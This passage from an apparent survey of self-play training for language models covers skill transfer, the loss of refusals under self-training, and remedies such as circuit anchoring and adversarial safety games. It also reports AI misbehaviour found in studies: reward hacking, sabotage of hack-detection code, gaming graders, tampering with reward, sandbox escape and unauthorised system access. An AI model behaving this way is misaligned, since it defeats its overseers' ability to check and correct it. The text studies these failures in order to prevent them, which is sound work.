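Here $\theta_e$ is the learner's parameters after $e$ rounds, and $\theta_{e/2}$ is its parameters after half as many. $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the prediction error on $y$, and $P_e$ rescales each parameter as the training method does. A sequence the learner has mastered has almost no gradient, and the gradient of pure noise points in no consistent direction, so the reward is small for both. CompassPlay's reward also compares gradients, but its reference for programming tasks was a set of outside solutions, while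 the reference here is the learner's own history.

The researchers then tested the learner on natural text, images, music and speech, none of which either network had trained on. Its prediction error fell predictably with the computing power $C$ spent on self-play:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain however long training went on, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times the computing power would remove about a fifth of the removable error. A learner that trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. The self-play learner could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its prompt.

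This is the clearest evidence that self-play can create a general skill, but the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest Absolute Zero model. The researchers used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not for the training itself. Training on human-designed artificial grammars worked better on text and code. Self-generated programs cannot supply facts about the world, such as the capital of Australia, so Cowsik and colleagues see the method as a complement to human data.

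### Mathematics from programs and poker

The Absolute Zero models were trained only on Python tasks, but their largest gains were in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 for the version specialised in code. The specialised model scored 3.6 points below the general one in mathematics before this training and 0.7 above it afterwards. Other groups' models, trained on programming problems written by people, gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

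This last comparison makes self-play look unusually good at transfer, but the models may have had different starting points. Yue and colleagues note that open programming projects usually begin with models already trained to follow instructions. These models have less to learn about formatting an answer, so they have fewer easy points to gain.

SPIRAL uses training tasks that are further from mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple trading game, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. They compared this with training models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

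| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, already trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

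Self-play beat imitation for every model. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly the full gain. Kuhn poker is a three-card game with almost no mathematics in it, so it cannot have taught the model much that a competition problem requires, but it can teach useful habits. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning and found that working through cases one by one was about as common in mathematics (71%) as in the games (72%). Calculating expected values was much less common in mathematics (28%) than in the games (78%).

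In a test close to a random-reward control, the opponent moved at random and training collapsed, which suggests that the gains needed real competition. Against a fixed opponent, the model improved at first and then stalled once it had learned to exploit that opponent. However, the three models that had only been pretrained gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two with further training gained only 1.4 and 2. Self-play may therefore teach much the same habits as ordinary later training, in which case it would add little to a model that has already had that training. Liu and colleagues' main results are average scores, so they do not show whether the models could solve problems they previously could not.

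### How far the gains spread

These results fit the view that practice on narrow tasks builds broad skill. Checking cases, keeping track of intermediate results and going back after a mistake help in most kinds of reasoning, and a model can practise them on any task where a program can mark the answer.

They also fit a more limited view, in which training makes a model use what it learned in pretraining, and the gains stay close to the checked tasks. Rahman and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained models on eight science questions with known answers and then tested them on mathematics. By the time the training reward levelled off, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained 32.3 points on MATH-500, and a Llama model twice its size had gained 7.3. Eight science questions are too few to teach that much mathematics. After training on eight puzzles about networks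 and grids, a larger Qwen model gained 21 points in mathematics, and a Llama model of similar size gained 9.1. Transfer seems to depend mainly on how much relevant material a model was already trained on, and Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may include memorised answers.

Training can also teach a narrower skill than the task is meant to teach. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether they label those examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of inferring a rule, which would not help it label new examples. R-Zero's training on self-written mathematics questions likewise raised a Qwen model's competition score but made it worse at following instructions.

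Nearly all of these tests have answer keys, so they measure whether skill carries over from one checkable subject to another. They are much weaker evidence of whether it carries over to economic policy or medical advice. Researchers could test that by training a model only on checkable problems and asking experts to compare its policy advice from before and after that training, at least while experts can still judge the advice.

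In older work at OpenAI, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and a larger model trained on those imperfect labels. If the larger model does better than the small one, it has generalised from weak supervision to the task itself. Leike (2024) reported in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this worked fairly well on standard language tasks, with the computing power behind the two models differing by up to four orders of magnitude. But it hardly worked for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the closest of these tasks to unchecked work because the answer depends on human judgment. Leike took the result as some evidence that training on human ratings will not scale, but noted that people make different mistakes from small models.

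### Skill without honesty

Even if skill carries over to many other tasks, honesty and concern for the user may not. Working through cases one by one helps a model win at poker and solve equations, so training on either task reinforces it. Admitting uncertainty to a user helps with neither task, and good play in Kuhn poker sometimes requires bluffing.

The available evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging. Leike reports that in OpenAI's experiments with school mathematics, training a model only for correct answers made it more accurate but made people worse at judging whether its solutions were right. Rahman and colleagues found that some Llama models rewarded for right answers quickly reached a perfect training reward with reasoning that did not support those answers.

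SPIRAL's models also became better at Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to persuade the other to accept a false statement. The smallest Qwen model won 49.6% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 84% afterwards. This shows that a skill useful for deceiving people can transfer as readily as case-by-case reasoning. However, the win rates do not distinguish skill at lying from skill at spotting lies, and winning such a game does not make a model dishonest elsewhere.

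Leike is more hopeful, arguing that drawing out a model's full ability would also help against deception. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch a model of similar size. A model that puts all its ability into its task should also have little left for plotting. The argument about monitors is stronger, although it requires a trustworthy monitor. As Leike concedes, a deceptive model could work honestly on almost every task and wait for a rare opportunity, which would take very little of its capacity.

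## Whether behaviour stays as intended during self-play

When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model with Absolute Zero, the self-play system for programming puzzles, the model occasionally wrote things that alarmed them. At step 132, it planned a Python function so convoluted that nobody could predict its output, in order to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

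The remark is less sinister in context. The model seems to have written it while acting as the proposer, whose instructions asked for difficult puzzles that a "test subject" would solve as an "I.Q. test". A model trained on plenty of boastful prose could respond to those instructions by writing about outsmarting humans, without any plan to act against them. The transcript does show that such text can appear when people supply no training examples, and the Python interpreter does not discourage it because it only runs the programs. But one transcript cannot show whether self-play made such remarks more common. Testing that would require giving the same instructions many times to the model from before training and the model from after it, then counting the remarks. The transcript also does not show that the remark influenced anything else the model did.

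### Refusals before and after self-training

Most measurements of premise 5 count how often a model handles harmful requests safely, which is simpler than the premise itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero training.

| Model | Safe replies on HarmBench (400 requests) | Safe replies on SALAD-Bench (over 21,000) | Refusals to write malicious code (160) |
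|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Code, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Code, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smallest fall on HarmBench was 18 requests out of 400, which could be chance. SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance for the models tested, and safety also fell for all four models on a further set of harmful requests. In a separate run that Shao and colleagues checked every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

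Refusals to write malicious code fell the most. The smaller code model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and one afterwards. Every task in Absolute Zero is a programming task that the model should attempt. Refusals may therefore disappear fastest on requests that resemble the practice tasks, though this evidence comes from only two models.

These models were not especially safe to begin with, since they gave harmful replies to about a third of the HarmBench requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started with three small chat models that already refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. It trained each one for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and separately with EVOL-RL, which teaches mathematical reasoning without an answer key. Refusals fell to about 70–75%, and most of the fall came in the first 200 steps. With EVOL-RL, the Qwen model went from 99.0%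 to 69.9%, Gemma from 98.7% to 75.4% and Llama from 96.2% to 72.1%. After 5,000 steps, Gemma's refusals had fallen to 61.2%. A larger Gemma model, with 9 billion parameters, refused 69.9% after 500 steps, so greater size did not prevent the decline.

A related system called SEAgent learns to operate a computer by choosing its own practice tasks, based on its recent failures. Shao and colleagues found that after this self-training, the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with reCAPTCHA tests, which websites use to keep bots out.

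On this evidence, premise 5 fails for refusals unless developers act to preserve them. But refusals are only one part of intended behaviour. Researchers often study them because they are easy to count, and they tell us little about whether a model is honest with its users or would sabotage their work.

### When only the notes and tools change

Self-play changes a model's weights. Many "self-evolving" agents instead keep their weights fixed and improve by saving notes, instructions or tools. Although this method isn't self-play, it helps to show how much can go wrong without any training.

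Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had seven models carry out harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. The agents saved notes on what worked, and the system retrieved the three most relevant notes for each new task. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests than before on all three safety tests.

Longer prompts can themselves confuse a model, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of harmful requests to agents that use a web browser, the results were:

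| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

*Share of harmful requests carried out*

The content of the notes therefore made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. The notes explained how to complete tasks but never when to decline them, and retrieving more of them reduced safety further.

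Some of the increase reflects greater competence. In the household test, Claude sometimes went from safe to unsafe behaviour once it had notes. In 39% of these cases, it had seemed safe because formatting errors stopped it from completing anything, and the notes mainly corrected those errors. Self-play could inflate measures of harm in the same way, because a model that used to write malicious programs that failed may learn to write working ones. Counts of outright refusals avoid this problem, so they are the more convincing part of the evidence on weights.

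*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to email, bank and health records. Depending on the run, each agent could revise its standing instructions, memory or tools. The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and agents without the updates failed none. This contrast greatly overstates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the updated agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). The difference is still clear, but because the researchers were searching for failures, neither percentage is a rate to expect in ordinary use.

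Updates to tools caused the most trouble. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. In a test on one model, Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning for using it looks harmless.

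Developers can delete a bad note or tool and get the original behaviour back. In Shao and colleagues' tests of agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the models did nothing unsafe when they had no memory. Changes to weights are harder to undo, because the same training that weakened refusals also produced the new ability. Going back to an earlier copy of the model restores the earlier refusals but removes the new ability.

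### Why refusals wear away

The simplest explanation is forgetting. Let $S(\theta)$ be the model's average probability of refusing a harmful request, and $g$ the direction in which training moves the parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ changes that probability by approximately

$$S(\theta + \eta g) - S(\theta) \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla S(\theta),\, g \rangle$$

Self-play can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even if training rewards nothing harmful. If the training score does not depend on refusals, nothing corrects a drop in the refusal rate. A model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests can hardly refuse more, so almost any sizeable change in the rate will be a drop.

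A second possible cause is that the model earns points only for completing tasks, so it may learn to complete any task it is given. A third is drift in the tasks, if the proposer gradually moves towards dubious material or stops setting tasks that exercise some kinds of behaviour.

Shao and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these. They saved the correct solutions that the 7-billion-parameter code model had produced during self-play, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The starting model gave safe replies to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests, the self-play model to 63.5%, and the imitating model to 52.25%. They inspected the tasks and solutions and found nothing harmful in them.

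Shao and colleagues suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the main cause. But the imitating model had no reward to pursue, so its larger loss of safety fits ordinary forgetting better. This also agrees with earlier work they cite, which shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The experiment covers one model and one set of requests, and Shao and colleagues call it preliminary, so it does not show that self-play generally preserves safety better than imitation. Imitation may have caused the larger loss only because it changed the parameters more. A fairer comparison would stop both kinds of training when the models had changed by the same amount, or had gained the same ability.

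Training with random rewards would test more directly whether reward pressure reduces refusals. If refusals fell just as far as with real rewards, changing the parameters would be enough to explain the drop. If they fell only with real rewards, optimising for the score would be a better explanation.

Yu and colleagues describe how tasks could drift. A proposer extends the patterns in its first examples, and early rewards reinforce some patterns more than others. The tasks then narrow and their biases build up, while scores on standard tests may still look good. This resembles Schaul's worry about gradual misalignment in a closed system, but drift probably explains little about Absolute Zero. All its tasks are programs from the first step, so the model never practises refusing, whether or not the tasks drift. Drift should matter more when a proposer writes open-ended requests. Researchers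 could measure its effect by saving tasks from early and late rounds, training a copy of the same model on each set for the same number of steps, and comparing the copies' refusals. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding outside tasks to keep up variety. This should also limit drift, though they did not test its effect on safety.

### Teaching the model to refuse again

If forgetting is the main cause, the obvious remedy is more safety training. Shao and colleagues tried this on the general 7-billion-parameter model after self-play, using 1,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was safer than the other. The model's safe replies on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. The improvement is only 13 requests out of 400, so it is weak evidence either way. The training also needed preference data from outside the self-play loop.

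Refusal examples had a stronger effect on agents with notes. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents that saved records of refusing harmful requests, alongside their notes on harmless tasks, largely avoided the rise in harmful actions. But they also completed fewer harmless tasks because they over-refused, meaning that they declined requests they should have accepted.

A milder remedy reduced performance less but was also less effective. Shao and colleagues tested a large coding agent whose refusals to write malicious code had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated notes. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. Its success rate on 50 ordinary programming problems stayed at 60%.

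### Holding part of the network in place

Liu and colleagues try to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. Their method, circuit anchoring, finds the parts of a network that produce refusals and discourages changes to them during training.

1. An auxiliary network called a transcoder rewrites the activity inside the model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For many harmful prompts $x$, the researchers calculate how much each feature $f$ contributes to a refusal:

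$$\alpha = \frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\partial f} \cdot f$$

3. They keep the features with the highest average contribution, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total, and record how active these are in the original model.
4. During self-training, each update includes a penalty for moving these features away from their recorded activity:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, g_{\text{anchor}})$$

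Here $g_{\text{task}}$ is the usual update, $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is the direction that would increase the deviation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To check that they had found the right features, the researchers switched them off in the Llama model. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The chosen features clearly matter, but other parts of the network must also contribute, since the model still refused almost half of the requests without them.

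With anchoring, refusals stayed above 95% in all three small models, and ability improved about as much as in ordinary self-training. After 500 steps, the larger Gemma model refused 98.5% of harmful requests and scored 64.6 for ability, compared with 64.7 without anchoring. After 5,000 steps, the smaller Gemma model still refused 95.8% of harmful requests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues added a separate reward model that penalised unsafe outputs. This slowed the loss of refusals but also held back the gains in ability.

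These are the best results for any remedy described here, but the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers obtained them. It gives the strength of the penalty in the main experiment as 0.1, then later as 0.8, and reports that refusals reach only about 90% at 0.5. Another group should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it. The reported over-refusal rate is "below 18%", so a model could still refuse almost 180 of 1,000 ordinary requests. Anchoring can also preserve only behaviour that researchers know how to locate. They found these features using harmful prompts and a clear idea of what a refusal looks like, and nobody has an equally simple set of prompts for honesty.

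### Making safety part of the game

Self-play does not train for refusals because they do not affect the score, so another remedy is to score safety too. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) trains three models in turn.

- An attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them more likely to succeed, for instance by wrapping them in a story.
- A defender answers them.
- An evaluator labels each answer as harmful, a bare refusal, or safe and helpful.

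The defender earns −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe answer that also helps. The reward therefore favours safe, helpful answers over refusing every attack. The attacker earns more when its attacks succeed against several different models, and loses reward for repeating attacks that have already worked.

After ten rounds, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.4% of the time on one public test, down from 13.9%, and 4.6% on another, down from 31.5%. Its reasoning hardly changed. Its score on a programming test rose from 55.9 to 56.2, and its score for following instructions fell from 86.7 to 85.7. These results suggest that safety training need not reduce ability much, at least in models of this size.

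The loop still depends on outside material. Tan and colleagues started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and nine ways of disguising them, and they used votes from several existing expert models to label the evaluator's training data. If those models make the same mistakes, the evaluator will probably learn them. The public tests use only fixed attacks. KataGo's defenders beat every attacker they had trained against and then lost to new ones. A harder test would therefore freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

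TriPlay-RL trains for safety alone, so it does not show whether safety practice would prevent the losses that Absolute Zero causes. An experiment could alternate the two kinds of self-play and measure refusals and programming ability throughout. If forgetting is the main problem, occasional safety rounds might be enough, because they would correct the drift before it built up.

### When cheating spreads

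The losses so far look like side effects. A deeper worry is that training may change what the model is trying to do. Suppose one coding model fixes a bug because the user wants it fixed, and another because it expects to be rewarded when the fix passes a test. The second model is reward-seeking, meaning it chooses actions for the score it expects. If the tests are thorough, both models write the same code and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one. They behave differently only when the tests have a gap or nobody is scoring the work.

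In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model finds such gaps. They taught a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

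The experiment shows that a flaw in a programming test can affect behaviour far from programming. It was not a measure of how often a model would start cheating by itself, because the researchers had made it easy for the model to find ways to cheat. The finding matters when a model helps to write its own tests, as in Self-play SWE-RL, because those tests may contain loopholes that no person has examined. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the Anthropic model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A test that only counts refusals in chat could therefore miss this misbehaviour.

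The most direct remedy is to make cheating harder. Clearer criteria help when a model does the scoring. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer 75% of the time with a written list of criteria and 36% of the time without one.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found another remedy, called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, plausibly because cheating with permission does not teach a model to break rules. Developers also need better tests, because the model still fails to learn the intended task.

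### Seeking reward across many tasks

Reward-seeking could also develop without such obvious cheating. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

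All the versions came from the same run, so differences between model families cannot explain the trend. However, the conflict was artificial, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards what its grader rewards than of how strongly released models seek reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread in such training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

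As training tasks become more varied, the general habit of working out what the scorer checks and then providing it gains an advantage over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a training run has room for 100,000 attempts, split evenly across the kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a specialised trick gets 10,000 chances to earn reward. If there are 1,000 kinds, it gets 100. The general habit can help on every task, so it gets 100,000 chances in both cases.

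If the prediction is right, premises 2 and 5 are in tension. A self-play system that keeps practising similar tasks stops improving, so its developers want it to invent new kinds. But each new kind leaves less practice for each specialised skill, while working out what earns reward remains useful on every task. Continually adding new kinds of task could therefore make the system both more capable and more inclined to pursue its score. A perfect checker would not prevent this, because it would give a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one the same score.

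The prediction does not mean that reward-seeking must win, because varied training should also favour other habits that help with almost every task, such as checking one's own work and reading instructions carefully. The prediction also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but developers may add more as they add tasks. Neither the prediction nor the o3 experiment deals with self-play directly. Researchers could test whether the prediction applies to self-play by giving two copies of a model the same amount of it, one on a narrow range of tasks and the other on a wide range, and measuring how often each does what its grader rewards when its users want something else.

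## What people still have to check

Researchers had to test the models separately from training to notice that self-play was making them refuse requests less often. With self-play, people don't have to mark each answer, but they still decide what the system practises on, what scores it and when training stops.

### Five levels of supervision

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying while the system learns. An environment here is the setting where the model acts, such as a game or a code interpreter.

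- At L0, people supply an answer, a preference or a verdict for every training task.
- At L1, people put their standards into a reusable scorer, such as a reward model or an AI judge with written criteria.
- At L2, the reward comes from something other than human judgment, such as running code or agreement among the model's answers. The tasks and environments still come mostly from outside.
- At L3, the system also generates or selects its own tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
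- At L4, the rewards, tasks, environments and model all adapt to each other in a continuing loop. People set the aims and safety limits and carry out independent checks.

One system can combine several levels. For example, ordinary chatbot training uses human rankings (L0) to build a reward model (L1). The levels below are the survey's own for the systems it classifies, and are based on its definitions for the rest.

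| System | Tasks | Correct answers | Checker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | People | People | A matching rule or code tests | L0 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | People | None; proofs get marks | A model first trained on experts' marks | L1 |
| Majority-vote training on a fixed list | People | The model's most common answer | A program that compares answers | L2 |
| R-Zero | The model | The model's most common answer | A program that compares answers | Between L2 and L3 |
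| Absolute Zero | The model | The Python interpreter | The Python interpreter | Between L3 and L4 |

People supply the environment in all five systems. R1-Zero is at the bottom because people had to supply an answer or a test for each problem. No system in the table reaches L4, which Yang and colleagues describe as an idealised loop.

The source of a system's reward matters more for oversight than its level does, because a higher level does not mean a more reliable system. Yang and colleagues classify Absolute Zero and R-Zero the same way on rewards, tasks and environments, but Absolute Zero's interpreter is a far more reliable source of answers than R-Zero's majority vote.

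### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in a paper usually means that people wrote no training tasks for the self-play stage, though they still supplied a good deal of other input.

| System | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A model pretrained on human text, the interpreter, the three kinds of task, the instructions for both roles, one example program, a list of banned packages, and the rule that a program must give the same output twice |
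| R-Zero | A pretrained model, the choice of mathematics as the subject, and the rule that the proposer earns most when half the solver's answers agree |
| J-Zero | A pretrained model, an existing judge that had learned from preferences curated by people and AI, and benchmark scores for choosing which version to report |

Bailey and colleagues, who do not claim to use zero data, record their own choices in unusual detail. They revised the Guide's prompt after reading the generated problems, and they used GPT-5 mini to filter the original list. At first, the Guide gave its marks in a usable format only 54.7% of the time, so they trained it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the rate to over 99%. They also noticed that the solver often got stuck in endless loops when it used Lean's `try` tactic, so they gave no reward to any proof that contained it.

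A person had to notice each of these problems and choose a remedy. The effort does not grow with the number of answers, since one rule about `try` covered all eight million attempts. But a mistake in such a rule would have affected the whole run.

People also have to decide when to stop training, since the reward may keep rising after the model has begun to get worse. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking the reward alongside a fixed outside test and setting a rule to stop when the two diverge. The answers to that test have to come from outside the training loop, even if training itself needs no outside answers.

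### What spot checks can find

If people cannot read every generated task, they can read a random sample. Let $f$ be the share of tasks with a flaw, $r$ the chance that an auditor recognises a flaw on seeing it, and $n$ the number of tasks audited. The chance of finding at least one flaw is

$$P = 1 - (1 - fr)^n$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 has a flaw.

| Share of flaws the auditor recognises | Chance that 500 audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
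|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | About 3,000 |
| Half | 22% | About 6,000 |
| One in 100 | 0.5% | About 300,000 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

An audit that finds no flaws can also mislead. If a perfect auditor checks 500 tasks and finds nothing, the true flaw rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 flawed tasks in a million. If the auditor recognises only half the flaws, that limit doubles to 1.2%. If the auditor can't recognise a flaw at all, all 500 checks would find nothing even if every task had it.

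A model might write medical questions whose answers rest on a study that its journal has since retracted. Auditors who had not heard of the retraction would approve every question. Auditing more questions would not help, nor would adding a second auditor who had not heard of it either. To catch the flaw, someone would have to know about the retraction or find it in a source that recorded it.

Random audits work much better for common problems that auditors can recognise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if 5% of cases would fail, 45 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 have a 99% chance. For rarer failures, it recommends using warning signs to choose what to audit.

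Developers can estimate $r$ by planting flaws. If auditors catch 12 of 20 planted flaws, they probably recognise somewhat more than half of flaws of that kind. *Comprehension Audits* describes a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. Such tests cover only flaws that somebody thought to plant, so they would miss the retracted study unless a tester knew about it.

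*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy on tasks that no single expert can answer. It uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without giving the right one. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out one a third of the time, so if the model's answers match on 10% of the questions, it is wrong on about 30%. The specialists don't need to know the right answers, but they do have to be correct about the ones they rule out.

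### Testing oversight before relying on it

An oversight method is hard to test on work that nobody can judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which means testing the method on a model that is better than some people at a task but worse than experts. The non-experts use the method to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result. If the work isn't good enough, the researchers change the method and try again, until they have one that should work the first time with no experts to correct it.

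Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in 2022, in which the non-experts could only chat with the model.

| | Exam questions | Questions on a story, with five minutes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In both tasks, people working with the model closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the model and the experts. But when the researchers combined the participants' exam answers into a weighted vote, the result was overconfident. It had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. An overseer relying on the vote would have approved about 16 wrong answers with near certainty. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which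 would not be possible in real oversight.

Later work suggests caution about generalising from this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of human–AI teams depend heavily on the task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tests sandwiching on a task closer to everyday work. A user without enough programming knowledge guides a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the process evaluates them. This is a harder test than multiple choice because the user may be unable to describe fully what they want, let alone check whether they got it.

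In a related design, researchers withhold known answers from training and use them only to measure the result, as Google DeepMind did in its debate experiment. A program can then compare the model's answers with the true ones throughout a long run, which would be expensive with human experts.

Both designs test oversight on tasks that have experts or known answers, so that developers can use it on tasks that have neither. Success on many tasks and with increasingly able models would make that wider use more reasonable. Researchers would also have to keep some tasks in reserve, because a method adjusted repeatedly against the same answers may work only on those tasks. But no such test can rule out a weakness that appears only once a model is better than every available expert.

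### What the companies review

The leading companies already rely on automated review, and people handle what it flags. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how that kind of review became harder as the number of training environments grew.

By spring 2026, an automated system reviewed all of Anthropic's environments before and during training, and people ruled on the ones it flagged. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing the problems.

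If 10% of environments were flawed, auditing 44 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one flawed environment. Finding all of them required reviewing every environment. During that review, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

Reviewing a model's behaviour during training can reveal problems that don't show up in its score. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

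To see what happens without such precautions, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew to be exploitable. In cybersecurity simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This is good evidence that flawed environments can do serious damage, but it does not show how much damage the company's reviews prevented. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

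OpenAI describes a similar combination of automated checks and human decisions. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of automated review that lead to a human response. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety case in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI describes a full safety case that meets the standard expected in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

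### Supervising the process instead of the outputs

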